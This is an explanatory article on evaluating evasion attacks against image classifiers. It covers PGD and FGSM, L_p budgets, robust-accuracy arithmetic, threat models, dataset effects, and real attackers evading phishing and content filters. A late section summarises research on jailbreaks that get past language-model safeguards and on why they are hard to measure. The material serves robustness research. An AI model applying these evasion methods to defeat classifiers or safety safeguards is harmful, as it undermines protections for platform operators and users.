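# Choosing datasets, input representations and L_p threat models for measuring evasion attacks

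## What an evasion attack is and how robustness is measured

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the highest-scoring label. Developers train the network on examples whose labels they know, then test it on examples it has not seen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model, usually only slightly, so that the model returns a wrong label. The model itself stays the same. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example.

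Evasion attacks predate the current interest in neural networks. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) cites work from 2004 on the linear classifiers in spam filters. Research grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely visible change to an image could make a classifier fail. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. Images remain the usual test bed, partly because pixel values are close to continuous, so an algorithm can improve an attack gradually.

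### Searching for the perturbation

An attack adds a perturbation, delta, to the original input x. Delta is a list of numbers as long as x itself. To choose those numbers, the attacker uses a loss function, which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it falls to 0.1, the loss rises to about 2.3. The attacker's problem is then:

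maximise loss(f(x + delta), y), subject to size(delta) ≤ epsilon

Here f is the model and epsilon is the perturbation budget, the largest perturbation the attacker may make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also require the perturbed input x + delta to be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The attacker wants to change the label but uses the loss as a stand-in, because the loss changes smoothly while the label changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for a search. A perturbation can raise the loss substantially without changing the label, and the attack then counts as a failure.

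Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to run this search. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) popularized a version that starts at a random point within the budget. The algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient and moves each pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, if a value is more than epsilon from the original, the algorithm moves it back to that limit, which is the projection. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is an older and weaker attack that takes a single step of size epsilon.

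A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, which gives a distance for each input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the average or median of these distances as a common alternative to measuring the worst loss within a fixed budget.

### The size of a perturbation

Both versions of the problem require a measure of delta's size, usually an L_p norm. For p of 1 or more, the L_p norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. As p grows, the entry with the largest absolute value dominates, and the L_infinity norm equals that absolute value. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formulas for the four cases in use, which the table applies to the perturbation delta = (0.1, -0.1, 0, 0.2).

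| Measure | How to compute it | Value for this delta |
|---|---|---|
| L_0 | count the entries that are not zero | 3 |
| L_1 | add up the absolute values | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| L_2 | take the square root of the sum of squares | √0.06 ≈ 0.245 |
| L_infinity | take the largest absolute value | 0.2 |

L_0 is a norm only by courtesy. Doubling delta doubles the other three values, but L_0 stays at 3.

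For images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an L_infinity limit as a maximum change to each pixel, with no restriction on how many pixels change. L_2 can stay small when an attack makes many small changes, and L_0 does not measure how much each pixel changes. The L_p ball is the set of all inputs within epsilon of the original, so it depends on both the norm and epsilon. With epsilon set to 0.2, the perturbation in the table is just within the L_infinity limit but exceeds the L_1 and L_2 limits. A claim that a model withstands perturbations of 0.2 is therefore ambiguous unless it names the norm.

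### Three datasets and their customary budgets

Most published robustness results come from three sets of labelled images. MNIST has handwritten digits in greyscale. CIFAR-10 has tiny colour photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The version of ImageNet that classifiers use has ordinary photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and animal. These photographs vary in size, and developers crop or shrink them before giving them to the model, commonly cropping to 224 x 224 pixels.

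| Dataset | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Customary budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 x 28, greyscale | 784 | 10 | L_infinity 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 x 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | L_infinity 8/255; L_2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | commonly 224 x 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | L_infinity 4/255 |

Mądry and colleagues used the MNIST figure for both training and testing. The other figures are the settings of a public leaderboard of robust models, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes. The leaderboard adopted budgets already established in the literature, which were meant to leave the image's true label unchanged.

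All these budgets assume pixel values between 0 and 1. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 8 levels. Some papers use the 0 to 255 scale and write the same budget as 8. On that scale the MNIST budget is about 76 levels, a change that anyone would notice. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls CIFAR-10 at L_infinity 8/255 the leaderboard's most commonly reported setting, but disputes that it is realistic.

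### Counting what survives

Once an evaluator has chosen a dataset, a norm and a budget, they can compute three metrics. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack. An input that the model misclassifies without any perturbation counts as a failure in both, since the attacker can leave it unchanged. The attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example.

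Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 360 of those 900. Clean accuracy is 90%, the attack success rate is 360/900 = 40%, and the 540 remaining images give a robust accuracy of 54%. In general:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy x (1 - attack success rate)

and here 0.90 x 0.60 = 0.54. The denominator matters. Anyone who divides by all 1,000 images, and counts the 100 original errors as successes for the attacker, arrives at 46% for the same experiment.

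The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so the attack succeeded on about 47.5% of the images that the model had classified correctly. This was a good result for 2017, and it came from adversarial training, which runs PGD on each batch of images and trains the model on the resulting adversarial examples, with the correct labels, in place of the originals. PGD searches for the delta that maximises the loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise that loss. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, which was 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. But ordinary training offers very little protection. On MNIST, an ordinarily trained network with 99.2% clean accuracy fell to 6.4% under the single step of FGSM.

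A useless model can also have a low attack success rate. In the same experiments, some small networks trained against PGD returned the same label for every image. If the ten classes are equally common, such a model has a clean accuracy of 10% and an attack success rate of zero, because no perturbation can change its answer. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to report clean accuracy next to any robustness figure, because a defence that badly damages performance on ordinary inputs may not be worth having.

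### Why an attack gives an upper bound

Evaluators want to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly for L_p balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice exact methods become infeasible as networks grow. Evaluators instead run an attack to search for adversarial examples. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that input, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is, because a better search might have succeeded. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

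The MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues make this concrete. They attacked a single adversarially trained model, at a single budget, with increasing effort:

| Attack on the MNIST model, L_infinity 0.3 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 random starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% |

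The model was the same in every row. These white-box results support only the conclusion that its true robust accuracy on this test set is at most 89.3%.

When an evaluator runs several attacks, an input should count as robust only if all of them failed on it. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another breaks images 21 to 50. Robust accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but 50% against an attacker who can use both. Carlini and colleagues recommend this input-by-input count over reporting the result of the best single attack.

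The bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and for 13 of them the robust accuracy dropped by more than 10% from the published value. They also found one reason PGD fails. The scores of one CIFAR-10 model differed so much that floating-point arithmetic rounded the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to exactly zero for almost every pixel, which left PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness without changing any predictions.

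A formal certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction for a given input. The share of inputs with both a correct prediction and a certificate is therefore a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. If the model still classifies 540 of 1,000 images correctly under attack and 400 of those have certificates, its true robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is between 40% and 54%, and the other 140 images are undecided. Certified lower bounds are often far too low, especially for models that weren't trained for certification, so Croce and colleagues leave them off their leaderboard. Carlini and colleagues add that a certificate holds only for the inputs it was computed for.

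### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The counts so far compare the model's output on the perturbed input with the label of the original. Some papers compare it with something else. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions:

- Prediction change: the model's label for the perturbed input differs from its label for the original input.
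- Error region: the model's label for the perturbed input differs from the true label of the perturbed input.
- Corrupted instance: the model's label for the perturbed input differs from the true label of the original input.

A handwritten 7 shows how they can come apart. In each row of this table the original image is a 7.

| Model's label before | What the perturbed image shows | Model's label after | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
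|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | a 7 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | a 7 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | a 1 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | a 1 | 7 | no | yes | no |

The top row is the case people usually have in mind. The three definitions agree whenever the model classifies the original input correctly and the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about image resolution, treats them as nearly equivalent in practice because accurate models and small perturbations almost always meet both conditions. That seems fair for a model with 99% clean accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 model above, at 87.3%, fails the first condition on about one image in eight before any attack.

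Outside images, the gap between the prediction-change and error-region definitions can be wide. Diochnos and colleagues study random strings of zeros and ones, where the correct answer is "yes" if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true list has 2 bits and the model has learned a list of 20. By their formula, changing the model's prediction takes about 10 flipped bits on average, so the model looks robust under the prediction-change definition. Under the error-region definition, the average is at most 3. An attacker can set the two bits on the true list to 1, which makes the correct answer "yes", and the model will almost certainly still return "no" because some of the other 18 bits on its list are 0.

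Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a mistake. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under it, while the other two can still give such a classifier a poor score. But applying the error-region definition requires the true label of every perturbed input, and an evaluator has a label only for the original. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues and most others compute it, therefore follows the corrupted-instance definition, with the dataset's label in place of the true one.

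## Stating what the attacker can do

The robust accuracy figures in the previous section were all measured against much the same attacker. This attacker receives a test image, changes each value by at most epsilon, and submits the result to a model they know fully. A threat model states such assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. Many papers give little more than a norm and a number, such as L_infinity 8/255, and leave the reader to infer the rest.

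### The assumptions in an L_p budget

An L_p budget implies that:

- the attacker starts from a particular input, usually a random one from the test set
- they can't replace it with a different input
- they can set the exact numbers that the model receives
- the changed input has to stay close to the original
- "close" means within epsilon, in a norm that the researcher chose.

The first two assumptions strongly affect how easily an attack succeeds. If a model has a robust accuracy of 54%, as in the earlier example, an attacker with one fixed image has a 46% chance of success. An attacker who can use any image needs only one of the 46% on which the attack works, and picking at random finds one in about two attempts on average. Robust accuracy is an average over inputs, so it is a poor guide to how often an attacker who can choose the starting image will succeed.

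Researchers often make the third assumption without stating it, as Carlini and colleagues point out. It is reasonable when the attacker uploads an image file. But an attacker who puts stickers on a road sign controls only the sign, and the pixel values also depend on the camera, the distance and the light.

Evaluators limit the size of the change for two separate reasons. The first is for measurement, since a small change shouldn't alter what the image shows and the evaluator can keep using the original label. The second is that the attacker supposedly needs to go unnoticed. Only the second is a claim about security, and it needs support from an actual setting.

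Not every definition of evasion limits the size of the change. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), defines evasion as generating samples whose classification the attacker can change to any class they choose, "often with only minimal perturbation". The word "often" means that large changes can count too. The definition also describes a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants a specific wrong label, whereas robust accuracy usually counts untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label will do. For some systems, only one kind of error matters. A malware author wants the detector to label malware as harmless and gains nothing if it labels harmless software as malware.

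### What the attacker knows

Any budget can be combined with any level of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, so they can compute the gradients that PGD needs. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but can often query the model and see its outputs. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. If it returns only a label, they can search for the boundary where the label changes and move along it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

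An attacker who can't query the target model can train a substitute, run a white-box attack on it, and submit the resulting adversarial examples to the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it can work because different networks tend to make similar mistakes.

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it through queries. Fresh random noise for each input can qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

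A white-box attacker can always ignore what they know and run a black-box attack, so evaluators can use black-box results to check white-box ones. If a black-box attack brings robust accuracy down to 40%, the true white-box figure can't be higher. A white-box attack that leaves accuracy at 60% has therefore missed adversarial examples. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this pattern hardness inversion and found it in several published papers.

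### Writing the threat model down

Carlini and colleagues say that every defence paper should state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, because otherwise nobody can test the paper's claims. An attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's weights or replace the whole picture. Without these details, the claim that a model "resists adversarial examples" is therefore either trivially false or impossible to refute. A testable claim about a CIFAR-10 model might be that it withstands an attacker who tries to cause any wrong label for a given test image, can change each colour value by up to 8/255, and knows the parameters and every detail of the defence.

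The statement also restricts anyone who tries to refute the claim. Suppose a paper claims robustness to perturbations with an L_2 norm up to 1.5. Carlini and colleagues would welcome a demonstration that the model fails under perturbations with an L_infinity norm below 0.1, but they wouldn't say it breaks the defence. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives an L_2 norm of about 5.5, far above the claimed limit. Within the stated limits, the evaluator should adapt the attack to the defence and make it as strong as possible. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

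These rules make a claim testable, but they don't make the attacker realistic. A claim about security needs a realistic attacker, but Carlini and colleagues give two other purposes for an evaluation that don't. The first is to find rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, while an attack searches for the failure directly. The second is to compare machines with people, who cope easily with many perturbations that cause otherwise accurate models to fail.

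### Attackers with a reason to attack

Gilmer and colleagues, most of them then at Google Brain, tried to work out which attackers a security researcher should worry about. They sorted them by what they are free to submit:

| Class of action | Starts from a given input? | What the submitted input must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | yes | look identical to the original | none found |
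| Content-preserving perturbation | yes | show the same content as the original | pirate stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | no | look like a real input to a person | disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | no | carry a certain kind of content or function | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | no | nothing in particular | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

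The pirate stream shows how much the first two classes differ. The pirate wants to broadcast a pay-per-view match without a copyright detector recognising it, so the input has to show that match. But the viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will tolerate cropping, a large border or a recording of someone's television screen.

The L_p threat model comes closest to the indistinguishable class. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules in their evaluations, with a random starting input and an L_p limit. Yet they couldn't find a product, service or system where the attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation. A subtle change might help an attacker avoid detection for longer, but if it doesn't work, the attacker can make a bigger change or start from a different input.

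Some of the papers gave examples, most often a stop sign with small alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras could spray the number plate so that it overexposes in photographs, which would defeat a human reviewer too. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed the field in 2018, and they accept that a realistic case for the standard rules might still be found.

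They also suggest checking whether an attacker could succeed by submitting unmodified inputs and waiting for a mistake, which they call the test set attack. For the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, this attack works better against the defended model because its clean accuracy is lower. The defended model misclassifies about 1 in 8 unmodified images, compared with about 1 in 21 for the undefended model.

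Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with the others about this and wrote a separate subsection to explain why. He thinks the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. FGSM is a predictable recipe that works on most undefended models, even though the inputs it produces are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. He would weigh accuracy under attack against accuracy without an attacker according to how often the system is likely to face one.

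Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate how often that has to be. Let A be the ordinary model's clean accuracy, z the accuracy lost through robust training, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The ordinary model then has an error rate of (1 - p)(1 - A) + p, and the robust model has an error rate of 1 - A + z. The two are equal when:

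z = A x p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model needs an accuracy of at least 94.05% to be worth using, before counting the extra compute needed to train it.

The assumption about the robust model is generous, since Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classified only 45.8% of images correctly under attack. If R is that figure, the break-even condition becomes (1 - p) x z = p x R, and p is about 15% when z is 7.9 percentage points. Few systems for recognising animals and vehicles can expect that many attacks. But Raff and colleagues note that the costs of errors can differ by orders of magnitude, since a fraudster may move stolen money beyond recovery while an honest customer pays back a loan approved by mistake. If an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 0.17%. Raff and colleagues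 advise most companies against building robust models, but that advice depends heavily on the cost ratio.

### Evading a content filter

A filter that blocks prohibited images on a social network is a useful test case, because people really do try to get past such filters. Gilmer and colleagues describe two of them. A harasser wants to post a compromising picture of a particular person, and a troll wants to post anything objectionable. The assumptions of a white-box L_p evaluation fit them as follows:

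| Assumption | Harasser | Troll |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from a given input and can't replace it | partly: the picture must show that person | no: any objectionable picture will do |
| Sets the exact values that the model receives | mostly | mostly |
| Must stay close to the original | no: the person only has to be recognisable | no: the picture only has to stay objectionable |
| A norm measures closeness | no | no |
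| Knows the model's parameters | unlikely | unlikely |

The second row is marked "mostly" because the attacker uploads a digital file, but the site may resize or otherwise process it before it reaches the classifier. Even query access is doubtful, since a site could ban users the first time they upload something prohibited.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) draw on Facebook's experience of fighting spam. They write that most papers on evading spam filters assume a single classifier that examines the content, decides whether to block it, and shows the poster the decision. They class Facebook's system as "invisible". Users of an invisible system may not know whether, when or why it has acted. Any feedback may come late and may reflect the action of another system.

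Gilmer and colleagues simulated the harasser on MNIST, where the equivalent requirement is that the digit stays recognisable. They attacked the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken at L_infinity 0.3. They changed only background pixels (those more than two steps from any pixel brighter than 0.7) but allowed changes of any size. Robust accuracy dropped to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, required no knowledge of the model and found an error after a median of six queries.

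Training with a larger epsilon wouldn't solve this. The background changes are so large in every L_p norm that a ball big enough to include them would also include images of other digits. The experiment is weaker evidence about real filters, which work on photographs with varied backgrounds, while every MNIST digit has a plain black background.

### How people evade classifiers in practice

The best evidence on actual attackers comes from phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector that passes pages to human analysts when it is uncertain. Among 4,600 such pages they identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and the researchers found no sign of optimisation. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reports similar results from 6,000 detection failures. Some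 detectors identify the imitated brand by its logo, and attackers can defeat them by leaving the logo out.

For *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) collected messages from five companies over ten months. All the messages had passed every layer of security before their recipients reported them. To analyse them, Boulila and colleagues had to build software that could overcome cloaking, in which a website shows harmless content to automated scanners and the phishing page to the victim. No perturbation budget describes the attacker's best move here, which is to keep the real page away from the classifier.

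These studies show that attackers use simple methods and that those methods work, but they can't rule out more sophisticated attacks that nobody noticed. The analysts would never have seen a page that the commercial detector confidently labelled safe, and people don't report emails that have fooled them.

Attackers outside phishing also try to fool face recognition. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 such attempts in the second half of 2020, made with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. US prosecutors say that a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The NIST taxonomy classes these as evasion attacks, although none of them fits within an L_p ball around an original image.

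*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to systems that detect intruders from network traffic. Outsiders can't see the gradients of these systems, and operators don't design them to accept outside queries. The paper also repeats the claim, from earlier work by Apruzzese and others, that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

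Difficulty may not be why attackers avoid gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark, rather than optimising an adversarial example. He also asks why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get through.

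Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences that appeared at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 89% tested only neural networks and 80% used benchmarks for their experiments. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) add that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger pipelines.

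### The case for small perturbations

Carlini and colleagues concede that the L_p threat model is "highly limited". They defend it as a necessary condition: a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. The reasoning is simple when the realistic attacker can make every change in the L_p ball, as well as others. Every adversarial example in the ball is then available to that attacker, so:

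robust accuracy against the realistic attacker ≤ robust accuracy in the L_p ball

The content filter meets this condition, since a prohibited photograph is still prohibited after a change of 8/255 to each value. A low L_p figure is therefore evidence that the filter is vulnerable, but a high one is only weak evidence that it is secure, as the MNIST experiment showed. The argument is weaker for malware, because some points in the ball may not correspond to any working program. It also assumes that the L_p attacker and the real one know the same things. PGD may find errors that an outsider with a few queries would not find, so a model can fail the L_p test and still withstand its real attackers.

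The other defence of small perturbations is that researchers can measure them. No known function can decide whether a change preserves the content of an image, but a norm is easy to calculate. As long as the original label holds throughout the ball, an evaluator can test the model on a huge number of perturbed images without anyone labelling them. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the L_p problem as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

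Gilmer and colleagues think this hope has failed. The best defences train more or less directly on the metric, and their robustness doesn't seem to extend to other kinds of change. Robustness has also been hard to evaluate, since later attacks had already shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their papers reported. Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing models on families of content-preserving changes that the developer held back from training. This is easier to measure reliably, but it doesn't search for the worst case, so an attacker who adapts to the model could do much more damage than the results suggest.

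### Looser rules for language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the L_p problem as a warning in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The problem had a clear goal, a bounded attacker and a simple metric, yet it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that research has since moved to large language models, where all three are missing. Nicholas Carlini, who led the 2019 guidelines, is one of the paper's four authors.

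The main example is the jailbreak, a text input that gets past a language model's safeguards and makes it produce harmful content. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so evaluators often use another language model to judge the output, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. It is also hard to limit what the attacker can do. An image's correct label depends on the image, so replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog isn't an attack, and researchers need a rule that keeps the altered image close to the original. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so a jailbreak has no original input it must stay close to. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model.

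Searching for the worst case is harder too. Text is discrete, which makes gradients much less useful, and people still find stronger attacks by hand than automated methods do. An evaluator therefore has nothing as dependable as PGD to run against a new defence. Many leading models are also available only through their developers' servers, and the developers may update them without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

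Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the field has finally left toy problems behind for real ones, which is roughly what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for. They agree that attacks on a loosely defined problem are worth publishing when the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, though, they want narrower problems with formal rules, such as a jailbreak limited to a prefix of fixed length. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on these, there is little hope for the broader ones.

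That last step is open to question, because a company can protect a deployed system with measures outside the model, such as banning accounts, and the system may never face an attacker who knows its parameters. Making it safe enough to use could therefore be easier than solving the L_p problem. Rando and colleagues accept that layered defences have clearly helped to protect users, but they object that complexity and secrecy prevent outsiders from testing such systems rigorously. A system may then look safer without anyone being able to tell how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

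## Choosing the dataset

The choice of dataset has a large effect on measured robustness. The adversarially trained models of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 89.3% on MNIST but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 attacker had a budget almost ten times smaller. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) report in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* that the best clean accuracies on the two datasets, measured without an attacker, differ by less than 3 percentage points.

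### What the data contribute

In MNIST almost every pixel is close to black or white, while photographs contain many intermediate values. Contrast matters because a change of 8/255 is large relative to a faint outline but small relative to a sharp one. The number of classes and their similarity also matter. Random guessing is right 10% of the time with 10 classes but 0.1% with 1,000, and an attacker may need a smaller perturbation if two classes look alike. The dataset also needs enough images to train a model, and wrong labels in the test set distort the model's score even without an attack.

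Ding and colleagues use an artificial example to show that the data can change robustness without changing clean accuracy. Take images with d pixels, each with a random value between 0 and 1. In one dataset, an image belongs to class 1 if its first pixel is above 0.5. In the other, it belongs to class 1 if the average of all its pixels is above 0.5. A perfect classifier exists for both, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to epsilon. The share of images on which the attack succeeds is then:

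first-pixel dataset: 2 x epsilon

average-pixel dataset: at least 1 - 1/(4 x d x epsilon²)

For images the size of CIFAR-10's (d = 3,072) and a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeds on about 6% of the first dataset and at least 91% of the second. In the first, the attack works only on images whose one important pixel is already near 0.5. In the second, the attacker can shift the total by about 96 by changing every pixel in the same direction, and the total is typically about 16 from the boundary. Real images aren't random noise, so this shows only that such differences are possible.

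### Rounding away an attack on MNIST

MNIST has a peculiarity that makes L_infinity attacks unusually easy to resist. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A defender can therefore round every pixel to black or white before the network receives it. Here is what happens when the attacker moves three different pixels by the full budget of 0.3:

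| Original pixel | After the attack | Original, rounded | Attacked, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |

Attacking the pixel of 0.05 has no effect, because the network receives 0 either way. Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold of 0.5, and about 47 of the 784 pixels in an average image are in that range.

Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding step to a standard network without adversarial training. The network had a robust accuracy of at least 88.6% under a white-box attack that repeats FGSM in small steps, close to the 89.3% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model.

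The comparison is rough because the attacks differ. Rounding also makes gradients useless, since a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a way around this, in which the attacker rounds the image as normal but computes the gradient as if rounding had left it unchanged. A stronger attack might therefore lower the 88.6%, but it would still have only about 47 pixels per image to work with.

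Ding and colleagues found further evidence when they rounded the MNIST images and trained a network for certified robustness. They could certify a correct answer for all but 3.00% of the rounded test images, with a clean accuracy of 97.65%. Using the same method on the original images, they could not certify a correct answer for 37.70%.

A defence that scores well on MNIST at L_infinity 0.3 may therefore have learned only the equivalent of rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. Its score is little reason to expect it to work on photographs, for which Tramèr and colleagues know of no similarly simple fix. Many pixel values in a photograph are near 0.5, where a small change can flip the rounded value. Rounding also destroys useful detail. When Ding and colleagues rounded CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network fell from 95.0% to 80.3%.

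A good MNIST score may not even hold when the same digits are changed in other ways. Tramèr and colleagues rotated each digit by 20 degrees before running the attack, and accuracy dropped to 65% for both the rounding model and the model of Mądry and colleagues. Without the attack, accuracy on rotated digits was above 95%. When they also flipped five random pixels, both models' accuracy fell below 50%.

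A failure on MNIST is more informative, because the defence has failed where a trivial one succeeds. It is still not conclusive, because the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is so large that a defence could fail there and be useful at 8/255, and because some defences suit photographs better than small digits. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) tests a defence that smooths the image. On MNIST digits shrunk to 14 x 14 pixels, the smoothing did more damage than the attack at budgets up to 8/255.

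*Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) calls MNIST a toy dataset for clean accuracy, since a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar training images gets 95% right, but non-trivial under attack, on the grounds that nobody had yet proposed a robust network for it. This is fair if "robust" includes rotations or the background changes that Gilmer and colleagues used to bring robust accuracy to 0%. That difficulty doesn't make MNIST a harder test for a paper that evaluates only within the L_infinity ball.

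### Comparing MNIST and CIFAR-10 directly

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in image size, colour, subject and usual budget, so the gap between 89.3% and 45.8% could have several causes. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) removed some of these differences in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*. They enlarged the MNIST images to 32 x 32 pixels, gave them three colour channels, and trained the same three kinds of network on both datasets. They trained each network 20 times per dataset, using the same 20 sets of random starting weights for both.

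Kunhardt and colleagues also blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts. Some networks classified the digit in the blended image and others classified the object, so only the task differed. To score each network, they attacked it with FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3, averaged its accuracy over that range and divided the average by its clean accuracy. A score of 1 means that the attack had no effect, and 0.5 means that the network kept half its clean accuracy on average.

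| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Blend, name the digit | Blend, name the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| ResNet50 (deep convolutional network) | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
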